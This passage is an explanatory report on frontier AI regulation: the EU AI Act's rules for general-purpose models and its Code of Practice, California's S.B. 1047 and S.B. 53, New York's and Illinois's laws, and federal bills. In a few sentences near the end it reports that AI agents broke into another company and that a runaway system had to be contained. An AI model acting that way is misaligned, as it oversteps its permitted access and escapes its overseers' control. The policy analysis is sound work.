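The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. All developers of general-purpose models would have to supply documentation and respect copyright, and those whose models posed systemic risk would also have to test for and reduce severe dangers. The deal gave Parliament binding rules enforced by fines, and it gave the self-regulation camp codes of practice as a way to comply, along with lighter duties for open-source models. CSIS describes the EU as having "scrambled"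 to cover generative models, and the chapter on models does look like an addition, because it divides models by capability while the rest of the law divides systems by use.

### Which models the Act covers

The Act has no precise test for what counts as a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offer a rule of thumb that a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters. The rule has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, because it can do only one kind of task.

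The stricter duties depend on "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Article 51* of the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

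According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP or of learning that it will. The developer can argue in the same notification that the model is less capable than the compute figure suggests. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it tells the developer. If it disagrees, the duties apply from when the model met the threshold, so a rejected objection does not delay them.

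A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the Llama model described earlier, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Hardly any customer does that much training, so in practice the duties stay with the original developer.

### What developers have to do

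Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models. As set out in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a developer must:

- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the authorities on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

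Developers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on use. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which is sensible because nobody can recall weights once others have downloaded them.

Article 55, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, adds four duties for developers of these models. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents "without undue delay"; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from intruders. The article doesn't specify a deadline in days for reporting incidents, how thorough an evaluation should be, or how much risk is too much.

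### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice was meant to answer those questions. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that implements the rules for models, appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. According to the Commission, more than 1,400 people from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments took part, and the experts received over 1,600 written submissions across three rounds of consultation. The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and a much longer one on safety and security for models with systemic risk.

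*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments. Some of the nine chairs and vice-chairs had shaped earlier responses to frontier AI risk, including Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and Markus Anderljung, first author of the 2023 white paper that proposed registration and safety standards for frontier models.

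The chapter is structured much like the Seoul commitments. A company writes a safety framework, decides in advance what risk it will accept, tests each model, and continues only if the remaining risk is acceptable. But the code is much more specific, and the company has to show its reasoning to a regulator. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

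The code is specific in places. Its section on theft, for example, requires a company's security to be able to stop, among others, a criminal group of roughly ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attempt. A foreign intelligence service could do far more, but the code covers such an attacker only through a vaguer reference to "other expected threat actors".

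### One model, from notification to incident report

Suppose a developer that has signed the code plans to train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The dates below are invented, but the intervals come from the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reprints in full, and from the Commission's two-week rule.

The company settles the size of the training run on 1 March. It now knows that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP, so it must notify the Commission by 15 March. It does so on 8 March. Its management must then approve a safety framework within four weeks, by 5 April, and the company must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of the approval.

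The framework divides each major risk into tiers that the company can measure. For cyberattacks, one tier might be finding simple software flaws, and a higher one might be breaking into a defended company network without human help. At least one tier must be beyond what the model can do. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, which the Seoul commitments did not require. These estimates could give the AI Office some warning, although companies have reason to be vague about their plans.

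During training, the company runs quick tests at points it chose beforehand, and before release it does a full assessment. Its testers need access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and they must try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as the relevant attackers would. They must also test the model with the kinds of tools that customers are likely to connect to it. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most of these evaluations. The British and American institutes complained in 2024 of having too little time, and four weeks would still be short for an agent that can work for days on one task.

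If the tests show, for example, that the model can break into a defended network, the company must hold it back or restrict it, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. It can proceed only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, with a safety margin in case the tests missed something or users find a way round the safeguards.

The company releases the model on 1 September. By then it must have given the AI Office a report that justifies the decision, describes the tests and includes random samples of what the model did in them. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter report at first and the complete one up to 15 business days later, when the public could already have been using the model for three weeks. The company does not need the office's approval to release the model. As long as the model remains among its most capable, the company normally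 updates the report at least every six months. It must do so sooner if, for example, it plans to give the model new tools that materially change what it can do.

On 10 November an attacker uses the model to break into a water company's network, and several pumping stations fail. The developer learns on 20 November that its model was involved. Its deadline for an initial report depends on the harm:

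| What the model's involvement led to | Time limit | Latest date in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 22 November |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | 25 November |
| A person's death | 10 days | 30 November |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | 5 December |

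If engineers get the pumps running again the next day, the company could argue that the disruption was not irreversible, but it would still have to report the breach within five days. Companies have longer to report a death, which makes sense because an attack can spread to other victims within hours, while it may take longer to establish how a model contributed to someone's death.

The developer must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm, even without proof. The initial report covers the dates, the victims, the chain of events and the developer's response. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days after that. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the developer can still be sued.

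The time limits all run from the day the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. In this example, ten days had already passed by then. A company that monitors its models badly therefore gets more time. The code tries to limit this weakness by requiring companies to look for incidents in police and media reports, research papers and other sources, and to tell users and business customers how to report problems.

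### The dispute over outside evaluators

A company that tests its own product has an interest in good results. The code therefore also requires qualified outsiders to evaluate the model, unless it is about as safe as an earlier model that has already been through the process, or the company has searched properly and found nobody suitable. An open call for 20 business days counts as a proper search. If the search fails, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable enough to release the model.

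The code's provision on third-party evaluation goes furthest beyond the wording of the law. CSIS notes that the provision is controversial in Europe and that the AI Act does not require such evaluations. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models but doesn't specify who should do it, and a recital (an explanatory passage without binding force of its own) lists both internal and independent testing as options. Companies can reasonably object that a voluntary code has turned an option into an expectation. Few organisations are qualified to do the work, and each additional group with access to an unreleased model is another possible source of leaks.

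The exceptions deal with the shortage of evaluators but create a loophole, because a company that sets demanding terms may well get no suitable applicants. Another provision partly makes up for this. After release, companies must give an adequate number of independent researchers free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe. Companies can't punish researchers who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. However, the companies choose the researchers, using criteria they publish themselves.

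### Who signed, and what signing changes

By 1 August 2025, the European Commission and the member states' AI Board had confirmed that the code was an adequate way to comply. About 26 companies had signed by then, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. In September 2026 the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was on the list.

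Signing the code of practice changes only how a company proves that it meets its duties under the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing, a company that doesn't sign has to explain its own measures, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point. The AI Office may also ask for access to the company's models more often, because it will know less about what the company does. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

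Signing the code gives a company less legal security than complying with an official European standard. Under Article 55, a company that complies with such a standard is presumed to have met the duties it covers. Signing the code creates no such presumption, and companies can rely on the code only until a standard exists. Signatories can withdraw at any time, but they would then have to prove compliance by other means.

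### Powers and fines since August 2026

The duties became binding on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. It said that during that year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office can now use its powers in stages, as Mondaq explains. It first demands documents, and evaluates the model itself only if the answers are insufficient. It can then require the developer to fix a problem and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that these powers apply wherever the developer has its headquarters, and that refusing a request for information is itself an offence. Companies that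 build products on a model can also complain to the AI Office if they think its developer has broken the rules.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, compared with the $10,000 fine that backed Biden's reporting order.

The AI Office sent its first binding requests on 29 August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance. The other set covered safety and security, outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. It followed a summer of incidents involving AI agents.

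### What the amending law postponed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission had proposed it because consultations in 2025 showed that companies and authorities were having trouble putting the Act into practice. The law is best known for delaying the rules for high-risk systems, the core of the 2021 proposal. The rules for uses such as recruitment were pushed back 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, were pushed back a year, to 2 August 2028.

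The amending law did not delay the duties for general-purpose models or the Commission's power to enforce them. The Commission's consolidated text marks no changes to Articles 51 or 53, and the 10^25 threshold is still in place. Rules requiring chatbots to identify themselves and deepfakes to carry labels also took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. The amending law added a ban, starting on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

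The EU therefore began to enforce the rules for model developers, which it had added to the Act late, before the high-risk rules it had started with. A company that uses AI to reject job applicants has until the end of 2027 to meet the high-risk rules, but the developer of the underlying model can already be fined for poor documentation.

### Too strict or too vague?

Meta declined to sign the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote that it "introduces a number of legal uncertainties" and goes "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted by Mondaq. Google signed but said it worried about the effect of EU rules on innovation. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

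The Commission replies that the code is voluntary, creates no obligations and only helps companies meet those they already have. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, also said that AI stakeholders had helped to design it and that it was "aligned with their needs", as the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reported. The Commission is right about the law, and Meta's refusal to sign is some evidence for this, since Meta continued to operate in Europe. But if the AI Office expects companies that don't sign to compare their own measures with the code, the code becomes the standard for everyone. Kaplan's complaint is strongest on outside evaluators, because the law itself leaves open whether companies use them.

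Whether the requirements are too burdensome depends on how many companies must meet them. The code's chairs wrote the safety chapter assuming it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. Companies that large can spend a month on testing, and most had already published safety frameworks. But the chairs cite estimates that hundreds of models may soon exceed the threshold, and many of these will be well behind the frontier. The chairs urged the Commission to raise the threshold or use capability tests instead, and to decide quickly when a developer contests its classification. Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary, which it can do without a new law, but more than a year after the chairs' appeal the threshold was still 10^25.

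Other critics find the code too loose. The law firm Latham & Watkins observed that it leaves several questions unanswered, such as the criteria for reporting serious incidents. A cybersecurity breach must be "serious" for the five-day limit to apply, but the code doesn't define the term. Many of its other requirements call for "appropriate" or "state-of-the-art" measures. Above all, each company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

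Some of the code's looseness is deliberate, because a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date and developers could train their models to pass it. The Commission has promised to review the code at least every two years. In the meantime, the AI Office can issue guidance, and it chairs a group of signatories that tries to agree on a common interpretation. These measures work reasonably well for testing methods. They work less well for acceptable risk, where the problem is that the EU has not decided how much it will tolerate, rather than that the science moves too fast.

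The AI Office could narrow that gap by rejecting poor justifications, but it needs staff who can recognise them. A company's report on a frontier model may describe dozens of evaluations, and the staff have to judge whether each was good enough to support the claim that the model is safe. The chairs praised the technical staff the office had already hired but recommended 100 people for its AI safety unit alone. They warned that if the Commission kept recruiting in its usual way, much of the best talent would go to bodies such as Britain's institute, which hires quickly and pays unusually well for government work.

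## How did voluntary promises become law in US states?

States set the first binding rules for frontier developers in the United States. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by mid-October 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). California's legislature approved a strict bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a less strict one, S.B. 53, which legally required the safety frameworks that companies had promised at Seoul. New York and Illinois have since copied most of its text. Several members of Congress now want federal rules, and some of their proposals would override the state laws.

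### S.B. 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced S.B. 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that took more than $100 million worth of computing and more than 10^26 operations to train. Biden's executive order had used the same number of operations. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety plan and publish a redacted copy of the plan. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from a weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, or harm on a similar scale from a model acting with little human oversight.

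The bill went further than any promise the companies had made. It prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required them to have yearly outside audits from 2026 and to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30 per cent for a later violation.

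The most disputed requirement was the "full shutdown". Developers had to be able to promptly stop training a model and shut down all copies of it, and to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure. Critics feared that this would end open models, because developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. The final text therefore covered only copies that the developer still controlled. This removed the strongest objection, but the requirement would not have stopped people from running copies made from published or stolen weights.

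Supporters of the bill included Elon Musk and two of the most cited AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They pointed out that it applied only to companies able to spend $100 million on one model, and required precautions that the largest of those companies had already promised to take. Anthropic requested changes, got many of them, and concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

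OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make the rules that affect national security, and that a state law might drive engineers and companies out of California. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought the bill would harm university researchers and small firms that build on open models. Others argued, as France and Germany had when they opposed the EU's rules for models, that lawmakers should regulate harmful uses and leave the underlying technology alone.

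Much of the debate over S.B. 1047 was about whether developers should be held responsible for a risk before anyone has been hurt. Supporters argued that negligence law already requires companies to take reasonable care. But courts usually apply that standard after an accident, when they know what went wrong. The bill would have required developers to apply it in advance to dangers that nobody could measure well, and companies had some reason to worry about how a jury would later judge their decisions.

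Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a model and would apply strict standards even to basic functions if a large system performed them. He accepted that California might have to act without Congress and should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted any law to rest on evidence about what AI systems can do.

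The objection about size was reasonable, given how quickly developers learn to do more with less computing. But it doesn't explain why Newsom signed a law a year later that also applies only above 10^26 operations and reserves most of its duties for companies with large revenues. The bills differ mainly in what they require of developers.

### The expert report

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li and other experts would help the state develop better rules. Li led the work with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published on 17 June 2025, did not endorse or oppose any particular bill.

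The experts took a lesson from industries such as tobacco, where companies had known about dangers long before the public did. They recommended that developers disclose more about how they test and protect their models, that outside researchers be able to examine models without fear of being sued, and that the law protect employees who reveal serious risks. They also wanted a system for reporting incidents, like those in aviation and medicine. They suggested setting the scope of the rules by combining training compute with other measures, such as a model's capabilities and how many people use it, rather than relying on compute alone.

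Under this approach, called "trust but verify", the state lets companies design the precautions because they know most about their own models, but it gives outsiders some means of checking the companies' claims. S.B. 1047, by contrast, would have let the state punish a company for taking too little care.

### What S.B. 53 requires

Wiener rewrote his new bill with the experts' report in mind, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. In the text of the law, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reprints in full, the legislators acknowledge that its main idea, safety frameworks, was already a voluntary industry practice among the major developers. They also found that not all of those developers were reporting consistently enough.

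A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, protect unreleased weights, respond to incidents, and manage the dangers of using a model inside the company. They must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and explain why they changed it.

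The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

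A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and say how far outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. Covering internal use is unusual, because most earlier measures focused on the release of models.

S.B. 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable. A large developer that fails to follow its framework can be fined up to $1 million, whereas the Seoul text behind such frameworks carried no penalty. But the law sets no minimum for how safe a model must be. It also omits the Seoul promise to abandon a model whose risks the company cannot reduce, so a company can be fined for breaking that promise only if its own framework includes it. This gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague language. A company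 could be fined for breaking a promise like "We will stop training if the model passes this test," but almost certainly not for breaking one like "we will consider appropriate measures."

The maximum fine is also small for companies of this size. At its May 2026 rate of revenue, Anthropic took in about $1 million every eleven minutes. Developers with revenue below $500 million face no fine for failing to report an incident, because the penalty clause applies only to large developers. A lawsuit or bad publicity would probably worry any of these companies more than the fine.

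The law took effect on 1 January 2026, the date Goodwin (2025) also gives, though some summaries disagree about this. It sets no start date for developers' duties and has no urgency clause, so it follows California's usual rule that a new law takes effect on 1 January of the following year. The 1 January 2027 date in the text is for the first reports from state bodies, which include advice on whether to change the compute and revenue thresholds.

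### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature had passed a much stricter bill in June 2025. It would have banned releasing a model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", required outside audits and allowed penalties of up to $30 million, according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted something close to California's law instead. Legislators gave up the ban, the audits and most of the penalty, but they won a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that both the California law and Hochul's proposal had allowed 15 days.

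Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would soon rewrite it. She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* uses California's definitions almost word for word and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York added a regulator, a new office in its Department of Financial Services that will receive incident reports and can write further rules on reporting and publication. Large developers will fund the office. Before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, they must file a statement naming their owners and contacts. The filing requirement resembles a licence, but the office has no power to judge whether the model is safe. Its power to write rules may matter more in the long run, because the office can ask for more information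 without new legislation. New York also requires companies to describe their precautions "in detail", which could give the office grounds to object to vague frameworks.

### Illinois's S.B. 315

Illinois revived the idea of requiring independent audits, which California and New York had dropped. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the company can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

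The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, and whether its internal controls work. This should catch a company that claims to run tests and doesn't. The audit won't establish whether the tests were good enough, because the law sets no standard for them. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, but the company may redact trade secrets and security details from the copy it gives to the state. Under the EU's code of practice, by contrast, the AI Office receives an unredacted safety framework.

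| | California: S.B. 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | Illinois: S.B. 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes, from 1 January 2028 |
| Incident deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the company has facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
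| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for staff who handle the risk of serious incidents | None in this law | Yes, for the same group |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties a year later |

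In all three states, a company must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For other incidents, the enrolled Illinois text sets a deadline of 72 hours, though some accounts give it as 15 days, probably by analogy with California.

The whistleblower rules cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger would have to rely on the states' general whistleblower laws, which also protect employees in New York.

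### A stolen model under the three laws

Suppose a large developer with customers in all three states discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that criminals have copied the weights of its best model. The criminals can now run the model without safeguards, and the company cannot get it back.

The company doesn't have to report the theft under any of the three laws. Each counts the theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and so far nobody has been hurt. Read literally, the 24-hour rule for imminent dangers doesn't apply either, because it also requires a critical safety incident. But if the company has signed the EU's code of practice and offers the model in Europe, it must report the theft to the AI Office within five days, by 6 March.

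At 9 a.m. on Wednesday 10 March, the police inform the company that the criminals used the model to shut down a hospital's computers and that a patient died as a result. The theft now meets the definition, and the deadlines begin:

| State | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New York | The AI office in the Department of Financial Services | 9 a.m., 13 March |
| Illinois | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | 9 a.m., 13 March |
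| California | The Office of Emergency Services | 25 March |

If the criminals are likely to attack more hospitals, the company must also alert a suitable authority by 9 a.m. on 11 March. The reports give the date, explain why the incident qualifies and describe it briefly. In all three states, the reports also cover whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. A company that reported in none of the three states would risk fines of up to $3 million in total, assuming these were its first violations.

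The wording matters if the evidence is less clear, for example because the hospital's system was already failing or the criminals used several AI models. In New York and Illinois, the company must report once it has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. In California, the reporting period starts when the company discovers the incident, so a cautious lawyer might argue that the company has to investigate first.

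An attack that only destroyed property might never become reportable. If criminals caused $800 million in damage without injuring anyone, the loss would fall below the $1 billion threshold. Even above that threshold, the attack would probably count only if the model had acted without meaningful human oversight, and an attack that criminals directed step by step might not meet that test.

The legislators' decision to wait for an injury before requiring a report is hard to defend. A warning would help hospitals most in the first ten days. A report made after an injury can help investigators, but it comes too late for the first victim. Reports of minor break-ins could easily overwhelm a small state office, and companies may fear that each report will help the next thief. Those are reasons to keep the definition narrow, but the theft of a frontier model is rare and serious.

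### The first year of S.B. 53

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a long guide to putting S.B. 53 into practice. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that dangers which were hypothetical when the law passed have since become documented concerns, including models that exploit unknown software flaws and gain access to other organisations' databases. They describe the law as a way out of the "evidence dilemma" identified in Bengio's scientific report. A government that knows too little to write good rules can first require companies to produce evidence.

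The law's clearest effect so far has been on other legislatures. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* recounts that Newsom called it a blueprint for other states. Within ten months, New York and Illinois had laws built on the same definitions, so a developer can write one framework and use it in all three states with modest changes.

It is much harder to tell whether the law has made any model safer. Companies were already publishing frameworks before 2026, so the existence of a framework is weak evidence of the law's effect. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 1 January 2027. Until then, outsiders can't count the reports or judge what officials did with them.

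The Carnegie report treats many basic questions as open, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and which incident reports officials should deal with first. It concludes that California needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models, and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. It also recommends preparing for AI systems that fully automate AI research and might then improve very quickly.

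These judgements are informed but not detached. Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 expert report, also co-wrote this one and has since joined Anthropic. Another of its writers now works for the California office that receives incident reports. The report's warning about incomplete information is more persuasive because it comes from people sympathetic to the law.

Support for mandatory transparency extends beyond people who favour heavy regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument for starting with disclosure but a weaker one for requiring nothing more, particularly if the reports reveal a danger and no state official has the power to act on them.

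### Attempts to override the states

Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws on subjects it has the power to regulate. The House of Representatives tried this in May 2025, when it approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1.

President Trump then acted without Congress, ordering the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. That is difficult when Congress has passed no statute on frontier models.

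On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the next serious attempt by releasing a draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, or longer if Congress renewed the ban, it would preempt state laws on how companies build AI models, but states could still regulate how people use AI. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

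The usual argument for preemption, that companies can't comply with fifty different laws, fits the three frontier laws poorly because their drafters worked hard to make them match. Slaughter and May's article counts more than 1,800 AI bills in 46 state legislatures by July 2026, and a developer can't train a separate model for each state. But developers can easily manage the remaining differences between the three frontier laws, such as 72 hours instead of 15 days, by following the strictest rule.

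A better argument for federal regulation is that the federal government has more expertise and authority. It has intelligence agencies and a national testing centre, while a state emergency office has neither. The states partly accepted this argument. California and New York may let a company meet their incident rules by following an equivalent federal rule, and Illinois accepts a federal substitute for its whole law if the substitute requires comparable outside audits. These clauses would let Congress replace the state rules without leaving a period in which no rules apply. Preempting state rules before a federal standard is in force would create such a period.

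When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar rules because many of them were "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reported.

### Rival bills in Congress

The federal proposals multiplied after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. They range from disclosure to an outright ban:

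| Proposal | Main requirement | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | A broad package on AI, with three years of preemption | Split into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by 17 September |
| FRONTIER Act | Risk plans, incident reports and outside reviews | Introduced on 23 July; in committee in September, with a hearing possible in November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The ability to suspend or shut down advanced systems | Introduced on 23 July |
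| American AI Security Act | A review by the NSA before release | Introduced on 18 September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development | Introduced on 23 September |
| Senate bill by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Proof of reasonable precautions, and a way to block unsafe models | Under negotiation in mid-September |

The FRONTIER Act, also by Obernolte and Trahan, comes closest to the state laws. As in California, companies would have to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks and report incidents. The bill would also create a senior post in the Commerce Department with the power to license the organisations that review them. It is much stronger than any state law in one respect. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk",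 according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Obernolte has said that the bill could become part of a larger package ready for a vote in December.

The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, revives the most disputed requirement of S.B. 1047. Reaction to the requirement has changed, partly because runaway systems were still a prediction in 2024 and OpenAI had needed to contain one by July 2026.

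Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote the American AI Security Act. It would give the NSA full access to the most powerful models before release, to find out whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Each review would take 30 days and could be extended once by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NSA would assess powerful AI models under new national security legislation*. Unlike the early access in Trump's order of June 2026, these reviews would be compulsory and would cover weapons as well as cyber capabilities. The 60-day maximum is a long delay in an industry that releases new models every few weeks, and about twice the four weeks (20 business days) that the EU's code suggests as a minimum for most evaluations.

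A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until federal rules exist, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. The bill also calls for international cooperation, presumably because a pause in one country might mostly help developers elsewhere. Other members of Congress have written proposals specifically for AI agents, including a draft by Senator Mark Warner.

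The Senate negotiations involved more powerful people. John Thune leads the Republican majority, Ted Cruz chairs the committee that oversees the Commerce Department, and Amy Klobuchar is the most senior Democrat in the talks. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, says they were considering a "duty of care". Under it, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. This resembles the reasonable care standard in S.B. 1047. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) says the draft would also override state AI laws, though according to Reuters it would override only those on certain risks from AI models.

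In October Reuters described a bill with very similar terms, probably the result of these talks, and the Iranian agency Mehr News relayed the details. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or injury to more than 50 people. No department could suspend a model on its own authority. Independent evaluators would examine developers regularly and report any immediate danger within 72 hours of finishing an evaluation. Companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

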